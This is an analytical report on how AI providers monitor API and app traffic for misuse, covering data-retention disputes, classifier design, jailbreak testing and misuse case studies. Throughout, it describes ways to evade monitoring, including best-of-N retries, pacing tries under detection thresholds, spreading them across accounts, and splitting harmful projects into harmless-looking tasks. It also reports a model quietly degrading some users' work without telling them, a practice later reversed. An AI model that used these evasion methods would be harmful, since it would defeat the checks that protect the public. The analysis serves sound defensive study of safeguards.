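The attacker spends less than $17 on 300 attempts, at the earlier estimate of 5.6 cents an attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguard fails even though it blocks about 297 of the 300 requests. Anthropic calls this method best-of-N jailbreaking and gives it as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests.

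Real attempts aren't independent. If a classifier recognises the subject however the attacker words it, the hundredth try is as unlikely to work as the first. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more than 1 per cent of the time.

A provider could catch the simplest version of this attack without keeping any text, by counting the requests it blocks from each account. 297 blocks would stand out on a small account but might not on a busy one. If a large firm sends 100,000 requests a day and the safeguard wrongly blocks one in 500, that makes 200 false alarms a day. An attacker who has the firm's key and spreads 300 tries over a month adds about ten a day, which is within the normal variation. With the text, the provider could see that those ten were all versions of one question, while the other 200 had little in common.

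How long the provider keeps records also affects what it can detect. If it keeps 30 days of text and raises an alarm at 50 similar blocked requests, an attacker who stays at 40 a month can still make 300 tries, but needs seven and a half months. Spreading the tries across 30 accounts is faster, because each account has to make only ten. To detect this, the provider has to notice that the accounts belong together.

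Some misuse never triggers a block. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example that Axios quoted, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many programmers ask such questions for good reasons, and these requests would not appear in a count of blocked requests.

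Together, these questions can still help identify an attacker. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask each of a series of questions like these. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to justify action. If the questions are independent, each further one doubles the odds, so the chance is about 1 in 390 after eight questions and about 1 in 4 after fifteen. A provider that doesn't keep a record of earlier questions can't combine them, so its estimate never rises above about 1 in 50,000.

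However, the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and in practice they are not. A penetration tester asks much the same questions as a thief, so even fifteen of them are weak evidence against someone at a security firm. If only 1 in 390 suspected users is an attacker, a company that suspended them all would cut off 389 honest users for each attacker. It needs more evidence before it acts, and the obvious way to get it is to have a person read the conversations, which many business customers object to.

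A longer record clearly helps in principle, but how much it helps is uncertain. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements of their new monitoring systems give no figures for how many split-up attacks the systems catch or how often they wrongly flag honest customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 30 days of history lets a provider catch most of the misuse that single checks miss, or only the careless attempts.

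### The dispute over retention in 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says the rule overrode customers' existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Customers could keep ZDR for older Claude models, but they had to turn retention on wherever their staff would use Fable. On Microsoft Foundry, that meant creating a separate Azure subscription.

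Subscribers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The change could be a serious obstacle for a bank or a hospital, even one that trusted Anthropic completely. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and they don't normally allow access by an Anthropic reviewer. *Zero, with an asterisk*, an unsigned web commentary, reported that the day after the launch Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, although Microsoft resells the model. The commentary accepted that Anthropic had a real safety argument, but criticized the company for disclosing the change in a 319-page safety document and leaving it out of the launch announcement.

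In a risk report in August, Anthropic defended the rule as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected customers to dislike the rule and saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

OpenAI, by contrast, planned to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing. The company agreed that the most serious misuse may become visible only across several interactions, and said that its existing checks for ZDR customers looked at each one separately. The new system is meant to find these patterns without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test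 the system, and added that The Wall Street Journal had read the announcement as a bid for Anthropic customers unhappy with the June rule.

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. The system would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company designed it with more than 100 customers and had talked to every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

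Twelve weeks after making retention compulsory, Anthropic began exempting some customers from it on the same models. One can defend this because Anthropic selects the eligible organisations, they may normally use the exemption only for their own internal applications, and its rules for Covered Models keep the real-time classifiers and other enforcement running on all traffic. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

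But well-known customers are a worry too. According to the announcement, some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. During the transition, a thief who steals a bank's API key may also get the bank's ZDR. If Anthropic was right in August about what it takes to catch sophisticated attacks, it gave up real protection in September to keep these customers.

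OpenAI's system seems to have progressed further since then. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, reported that OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers in phases on 22 September. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for that month. Its guide to API data now refers readers to an appendix of the paper, so it evidently exists.

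Anthropic had hoped to make its system broadly available in the autumn. The sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers and states that applying doesn't guarantee access. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Anthropic extended the temporary ZDR offer to that model too. So five months after the June rule, some businesses could still use Anthropic's strongest public model without either the 30 days of stored history or the system meant to replace it.

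### How the two systems work

Both companies let software scan the customer's text but do not let their employees read it. They differ in how much text the software scans and who receives the result.

According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's customer instructions, Private Safety Processing starts when a safety classifier refers an exchange to it or a sampling rule selects one. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where the record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry with the record's location, but no copy of the record. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI can't open the record with its key alone.

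Automated systems then examine related records together. If they find something, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees with the decision can look up the records and choose to show them to OpenAI.

OpenAI also has a version for customers that don't hold the records themselves, called Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off). OpenAI stores the encrypted content on servers it manages, and its staff can't review the content unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can impose this on a particular customer for a particular model if it gives written notice first.

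Anthropic's system has three parts that a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. The review software examines "a rolling window of traffic" for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a credential. It sends flags to the customer, whose staff decide what happened. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, was among the customers who praised the arrangement.

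| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the records | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's under Private Retention | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Encryption keys | Customer can manage its own | Customer can manage its own |
| What the detector reads | Exchanges that a classifier refers, and a sample of others | A rolling window of traffic |
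| Who receives the alert | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer |
| Who decides what to do | OpenAI on enforcement; customer on its own investigation | Customer's staff review the flag; Anthropic's role is less clear |

OpenAI's sampling could be a weakness. Take the attacker who splits a project into eight harmless-looking questions. By design, no classifier refers any of them, so the detector gets only those that the sampling rule happens to pick. If it picked one exchange in ten at random, the chance of storing at least two of the eight would be

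1 − 0.9^8 − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 ≈ 19%

In the other 81 per cent of cases, the detector would have nothing to compare. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and OpenAI may sample more heavily around anything suspicious. At the same rate, a longer project of 50 questions would almost certainly have two or more stored. Anthropic's description suggests a complete window of traffic, which would not depend on chance sampling.

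The detector has to read the text, so encryption can't hide the text from it. The customer is trusting the provider to let only the detector read it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure, explained that confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider, such as the customer, verify which program is running there. Tetali also listed problems with these designs, including software updates. If the provider changes the detector, a customer who verified the old one has to verify the new one too.

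In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research thought a system like OpenAI's was entirely feasible, because security teams have long worked with signals instead of raw data, but that it would be hard to verify. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Both designs still involve a 30-day record or something close to it, but the customer now holds it and has to protect it and do most of the investigation when an alert arrives.

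Separate storage may also make it harder to link activity across customers. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. If an attacker uses stolen keys from three companies, the related records are in three cloud accounts, each under its own set of keys. The provider could compare the alerts, or short fingerprints of the text, without pooling the text. Neither announcement explains whether the detector makes such comparisons between customers, and no single customer can make them.

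### When the misuser receives the alert

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the danger comes from inside a well-run company. Suppose a bank employee uses Fable to look for ways into a competitor's network. The bank's security team gets the alert, can read the conversation, knows who sent it and can quickly tell whether the employee was doing an authorised test. Anthropic, which can see the text but not the bank's staff list, would probably be slower and less accurate. Alerting the customer also works well if a thief has stolen one of the bank's API keys, because the bank can check whether the traffic is its own and cancel the key.

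It works less well when the customer sells a product built on the model. The customer may know little more about a user than an email address, and has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a user who pays a lot. Anthropic already allows the sellers of some products built on Claude to pass the temporary ZDR offer on to their own business customers, which adds another company between the provider and the person typing.

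In the worst case, the customer is the attacker, perhaps a small consultancy that someone set up to get access. The attacker then receives the alerts, and learns from whether one arrives if the last method was detected. By changing the method each time it is detected, the attacker eventually has a tested way to avoid the monitor.

OpenAI's design partly addresses this, since the company receives its own signal and can suspend a customer without their cooperation. Anthropic emphasises in its announcement that its employees don't need to review anything, and that the customer's staff take over once the software raises a flag. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the system still lets the company police malicious use. Since Anthropic runs the detector, it could presumably at least count the flags and cut off a customer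 with too many. But if Anthropic relies on customers to report themselves, the system does almost nothing against a dishonest one.

A dishonest customer can also interfere with the records. OpenAI instructs customers not to delete them before the 30 days are over, according to Convective, but a customer who owns the storage can presumably delete them anyway or withdraw the key. OpenAI would still have its index, so it could notice that records were missing and treat that as suspicious. The Stack reported that Anthropic's customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If those policies can be shorter than 30 days, a customer could shorten the history so much that the detector had little to compare.

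OpenAI can also take a stronger measure, which it calls Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. This lets OpenAI see as much as it would for an ordinary API customer, at least for flagged content. However, it must first notify the customer in writing. An honest company can keep the notice quiet while OpenAI investigates a dishonest employee, but a company that is itself dishonest can stop, move to another provider, or switch to a model that anyone can download. OpenAI can't recover anything the company had already sent under ZDR.

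Alerts that contain no text cause a different problem for honest customers. OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity whether a penetration tester had permission. If OpenAI suspends the customer as a precaution, the customer can appeal only with records it may have promised not to show anyone. For example, a law firm defending a client accused of hacking could find that the evidence that would clear its account is privileged. Tetali also named appeals among the challenges, along with incidents, where the provider may urgently need to know what happened and only the customer has the records.

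The providers can reduce these risks by being careful about who qualifies. It is sensible to send alerts about a customer's own staff to a large bank with a security department, but not to a consultancy that registered six months ago. Both providers approve customers individually, so they could refuse newcomers these terms until they had a record of normal use under the standard 30 days. They could also keep a copy of the most serious alerts and delay the customer's copy until someone had decided whether the customer was a suspect. A regulated customer might well object to the delay, because its security team would be uninformed during the hours when a stolen key does the most damage.

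## How dangerous requests are blocked on each channel

Stored conversations mostly help a company find misuse after its model has answered. To stop an answer from going out, the company needs safeguards that work during the request. Anthropic has published a lot of detail about Claude Fable's safeguards, which run in its apps, on its API and on the cloud platforms. The classifiers are much the same everywhere, but what happens after a block depends on the channel.

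### Fable's classifiers

Fable 5 checks for hacking in two steps, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe first screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a request. If the probe flags something, a classifier, which is a separate language model, reads the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

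The block can come late in a task. In one test, testers asked the model to exploit flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Someone might therefore get some preparatory work out of Fable before being blocked.

Other classifiers look for dangerous biology and chemistry, distillation, and some kinds of work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that these classifiers check everything the model reads. A file or a search result can therefore cause a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

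For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
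| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, repairing known flaws | Allow |

The second group includes much of a penetration tester's ordinary work, which Anthropic blocks for everyone on Fable. Professionals have to go through its verification programme instead.

### The safety margin

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

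At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The share was higher on demanding work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reported that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8 per cent of tasks.

The blocks also fell unevenly across users, which averages don't show. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist met blocks constantly while a lawyer might never have met one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why a narrower filter was hard to build. Researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and people who make live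 vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone planning a poisoning could describe a project in the same words. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone.

The margin can also affect work unrelated to the blocked subjects. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by a developer known as paddo (2026), points out a footnote in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interrupted tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

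### What happens after a block

Most Claude apps automatically send a blocked request to an Opus model, which answers in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can rephrase the request or choose another model.

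When Anthropic blocks a request on the API, it returns a reason, with a category such as cybersecurity. The request isn't sent to another model by default, but developers can write their own code to do this or ask Anthropic to do it on its servers. The refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means that a request succeeded, so a carelessly written program might treat it as an ordinary but empty answer.

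Because of this difference, outside testers, most of whom used the API, had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let Opus try the request. The two choices measure different things. A customer comparing models for contract work probably wants the second, since it is closer to what an app user gets.

By November, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. The company's test results suggest a reason. The newer Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored 81.3 per cent at rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Sending a hacker's blocked request to Opus 5.5 would make much less sense if that model's own safeguards failed.

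Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request if a classifier blocks it before the answer starts. It does charge for blocked biology, distillation and AI-development requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It makes the fewest mistakes in those categories, so it rarely charges an honest user for a wrongful block. If the API follows the same rule, the argument that metering makes attackers pay for their failures is weak for cybersecurity requests to Fable, because many failed requests would be free.

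The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, also affects how it handles dangerous requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, once through the API without a system prompt and once with a nearly final version of the Claude app's system prompt. Its responses were harmless 96.94 per cent of the time on the API and 98.51 per cent in the app, so harmful responses were about half as common in the app. The app also refused more harmless requests, 0.49 per cent against 0.01 per cent on the API. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58 per cent of the time on the API and 96 per cent in the app, with wide margins of error.

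Protection is weakest on a bare API because developers can write their own instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable protections, but a developer who wants a more compliant model can leave them out. The classifiers for hacking and biology don't depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, without finding any. This is less reassuring because, according to the system card, most of the work went into a public competition to attack a different model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

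Unlike API customers, the contestants also couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Their 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. A program on OpenAI's lowest paid tier could send 100,000 requests in 20 minutes. The competition was therefore a better test of Fable in an app than on an API.

Anthropic's automated tester worked more like an attacker using the API. It could use up to 400 turns on a short hacking task, rewind after a block and split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 5 per cent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. The improvement is large, although many of the tasks were simple. The gap also means that a blocked attacker falls back to a less capable model that is much easier to misuse. paddo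 noted that in Anthropic's attack tests for Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the fallback model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got further than the contestants. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test and didn't measure how Fable compared with other models.

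Another outside tester found that Fable complied with none of the tester's harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The two results suggest that Fable's safeguards stopped people who copied a method from the internet but not specialists who developed a new one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

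### The June 2026 bypass

The report that led to the export-control order came from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even its small Haiku 4.5.

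Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to this method, not to attacks on Fable in general. Retries might still defeat the classifier eventually, but Anthropic said the answers that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so it more often interrupted programmers who had never tried to bypass the safeguards. If the bypass really gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku, the new classifier caused a lot of disruption for little extra safety, though it probably helped Anthropic get the order lifted. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed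 that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a five-level scale for rating jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

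One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale would have given officials and Anthropic a common way to discuss Amazon's report. A jailbreak's rating also falls whenever a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, even though the attacker can do just as much damage.

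### Changes since the launch

On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. With advice from outside experts, the company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still triggered a fallback. The update came first to Anthropic's apps and API, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow, so for a time the same harmless question could get a Fable answer in the app and a refusal through a cloud platform.

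In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting ordinary users look for flaws in source code. The new model was better at hacking, so the company again chose a wider safety margin. Anthropic still reported fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed in November, again with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Results from its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), suggest what the biology safeguards withhold. Teams had 16 hours to work on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it. For Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days.

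No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was still below its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that these tests would give warning before a model crosses it.

### Flags, reviews and bans

A wide safety margin makes a flag weak evidence against the person who set it off. Suppose that classifiers flag 5 per cent of a million sessions, and that 100 of the million are malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, the malicious share of flagged sessions is only

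100 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000,000) = 0.2%

The other 49,900 flagged sessions are harmless. At five minutes per session, a reviewer would need about 4,170 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read all 50,000 and find at most 100 attackers. If each session came from a different person, banning every flagged account instead would remove 499 honest customers for each attacker.

The company can narrow the list with a second automated check. If that check kept 80 of the 100 malicious sessions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, 579 sessions would remain, which a reviewer could read in about 48 hours. The check would miss the other 20 malicious sessions. Only about one in seven of the remaining sessions would be malicious, so a person needs to review them before the company bans anyone.

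Counting repeated flags is of limited help in identifying attackers, because a toxicologist using Fable might set off the biology classifier every working day, while a careful attacker might do so only once. The August update probably made repeated biology flags more informative, because fewer of them now come from patients and students.

Blocking a request requires much less certainty than banning a user, because a wrongly blocked app user still gets an answer from Opus instead, while a wrongly banned user loses the service. Anthropic can therefore justify blocking one session in twenty, but not suspending accounts on the same evidence.

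### OpenAI's checks on API traffic

OpenAI runs extra automated checks on API use of models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity across a customer's traffic passes a certain threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the customer's access to these models while it reviews the activity. The customer's program then receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". The restriction normally seems to last seven days, unless the customer appeals successfully.

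OpenAI can tolerate an occasional suspicious request from a customer on standard terms because it keeps the text and can review it later. It has no such record for customers with zero data retention, which is presumably why it blocks their suspicious requests one by one, sometimes partway through the model's answer. This may interrupt an honest security firm more often than standard terms would.

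OpenAI expects the checks to affect only a small part of traffic and says it is still calibrating them. It also leaves some of the checking to developers. It advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with what the target's owner has agreed to, and to stop the agent if nobody is available to review a doubtful one. In Codex, OpenAI provides some restrictions itself by running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

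### One subscriber or thousands of users

If a ChatGPT subscriber tries to write ransomware, OpenAI can read the conversation and close one account. A mistaken closure affects one person. The main weakness is that the subscriber may return with another email address and card.

Suppose a contract-checking firm that uses OpenAI's API has 5,000 users, and one of them makes a dangerous request. If the firm doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI may have to suspend all 5,000 to stop that one. A week without the model could ruin a small firm, so OpenAI has good reason to hesitate, and the delay helps the attacker.

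A large customer will have some bad users even if it is honest. If one person in 10,000 tries something dangerous, a firm with 50,000 users should expect about five attempts. Suspending the firm after the first one would punish it for its size. It would be fairer to judge the firm on whether it identifies its users, responds to warnings and removes the people responsible.

Anthropic's refusal categories can help a firm identify users who make dangerous requests. The firm's program could count how often each user triggers a cybersecurity refusal, and a person could review the users with the most. This relies on the firm being honest. If the firm itself is the attacker, the provider should suspend the whole organisation.

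### Restrictions that users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Fable 5, one safeguard on every channel made the model give worse help with some AI development work without telling the user. The company worried that Fable would speed up other developers' work on powerful AI systems without good safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card on measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such work, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train very large models.

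The one advantage of hiding a restriction is that it keeps attackers from learning which wordings fail and trying others. But the harm to honest users was serious. An engineer whose training code ran badly might have spent days looking for their own mistake, and a researcher comparing models might have published a result distorted by the safeguard. Because nobody could tell when it was active, even people whose work had nothing to do with building AI had reason to doubt Fable's answers.

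Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* made the same distinction. It accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even if they were frustrating, but called the hidden limits the damaging part.

Anthropic changed the policy two days after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told Wired, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the company's notice to developers, reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reported that Anthropic accepted Fable might refuse more queries as a result. Willison welcomed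 the change but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

How much a user can see now depends on who built the product:

| Route | After a flag | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Opus answers, or the conversation pauses | The user, from a notice |
| Claude API, default settings | Request refused | The developer, from the reason and category |
| Claude API with fallback on Anthropic's servers | Opus answers | The developer, from a record in the response |
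| OpenAI API, cybersecurity checks | Access may stop for one user or the whole organisation | The developer, from an error code |

On the last three routes, the developer decides what to tell the person who typed the request. Suppose the contract-checking firm uses Fable with fallback turned on, and a supplier's contract includes a long appendix on network security that sets off a classifier. Opus analyses the contract instead, and the firm's program can display the result as if it had come from Fable. The office manager would then not know that a weaker model had done the work, even though Anthropic had told the firm.

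## Who misuses the models, through which channel, and whether payment deters them

Stolen API keys appear repeatedly in the misuse cases that AI companies have published, along with unofficial resellers and thousands of accounts in false names. Other attackers took out subscriptions. Even if a firm that builds on an API checks its users and answers every warning, an attack can still come through its account if somebody steals its key.

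Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the largest recent collection of cases. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and fraud to surveillance and weapons design. Those responsible used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable, so most of the evidence concerns models with weaker safeguards than Fable's.

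The table lists the most informative cases about access, roughly newest first, including earlier ones from Anthropic and Microsoft.

| Case | Date | Means of access | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Account metadata and irregular activity |
| Platform for virus researchers | From May 2026 | Resellers, a zero-retention service, later consumer subscriptions | A biology classifier blocked a request |
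| Dating-app fraud | April 2026 | API resellers | Not stated |
| Attacks on European political parties | Spring 2026 | Stolen API keys | Not stated |
| Surveillance system for Mali | First half of 2026 | One subscription | Not stated |
| Iranian phishing and spyware | First half of 2026 | Free accounts | Not stated |
| Copying of Claude by three Chinese labs | Reported February 2026 | Fraudulent accounts on the API and cloud platforms | IP addresses, request metadata, tips from other companies |
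| Espionage through Claude Code | September 2025 | Accounts of an unstated kind | Suspicious activity |
| Sale of stolen Azure access | From July 2024 | Stolen API keys | Customers' keys were producing banned images |

Counting the rows wouldn't show which channel attackers prefer, because Anthropic picked its cases for being notable or new and says they aren't typical. A company also can't report misuse it doesn't notice, and it is more likely to notice misuse in a subscriber's stored chats than in traffic under zero data retention.

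Even a complete count of attackers wouldn't show which channel has the higher rate of misuse without the number of customers on each. Suppose a company catches 60 attackers among 10 million subscribers and 40 among 100,000 API customers. The rate per customer is then about 67 times higher on the API. But if each API customer has 1,000 users, the rate per person is 15 times lower than among subscribers. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft gives such figures in its reports, so outsiders can't calculate either rate.

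### Subscribers and free users

Some serious misuse needs neither high rate limits nor an API. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The subscriber designed it to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring agency staff to provide a court order.

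The consultant used Claude for the software engineering, but the finished system ran on other models on the agency's own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. A few hundred dollars in subscription fees or API charges would hardly have mattered to a project of this size. To stop it, Anthropic needed to recognise what the consultant was building before it was complete.

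An Iranian attacker spent even less, using free Claude accounts spread over 16 organisations with one member each. The attacker built fake login pages and spyware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the attacker split the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks. Requiring any payment might have been an obstacle, since the attacker would have needed a working card for each account. The companies already keep their strongest models off the free plans, so this attacker would have had to pay, or steal, to use one.

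### Stolen API keys

Anyone who has an API key can use it. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, using only other people's keys. According to Anthropic, the activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys that developers had left in them by mistake. The program then spread its requests across the working keys, so that they mixed with the owners' normal traffic.

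This one person broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. They took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. They combined the stolen material with data from earlier leaks and published a tool on the dark web for searching by name for people connected with the political movement.

Other criminals came across AI keys while stealing something else. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several companies' models. The criminal then switched from their own keys to the vendor's and attacked about thirty AI companies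 in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

A thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run a model at the owner's expense, which also makes the owner look responsible for that use. An identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the thief is using the account of someone who has already passed it.

This is why Anthropic cites stolen credentials as a reason for monitoring, although Help Net Security pointed out that requests from a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Suppose the contract-checking firm normally sends supplier agreements during office hours, and someone starts using its key to ask about remote logins at three in the morning. A security company might ask the same questions every day, so they stand out only when compared with this firm's earlier traffic.

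Criminals can also steal subscribers' access in a similar way. Some set up websites offering cheap access to several AI models and persuaded visitors to install programs that imitated Claude Code and other tools. The programs copied the visitors' keys and login sessions. If a victim noticed and reset the account, the program could send the criminals the new session.

### Microsoft's case against the sellers of Azure access

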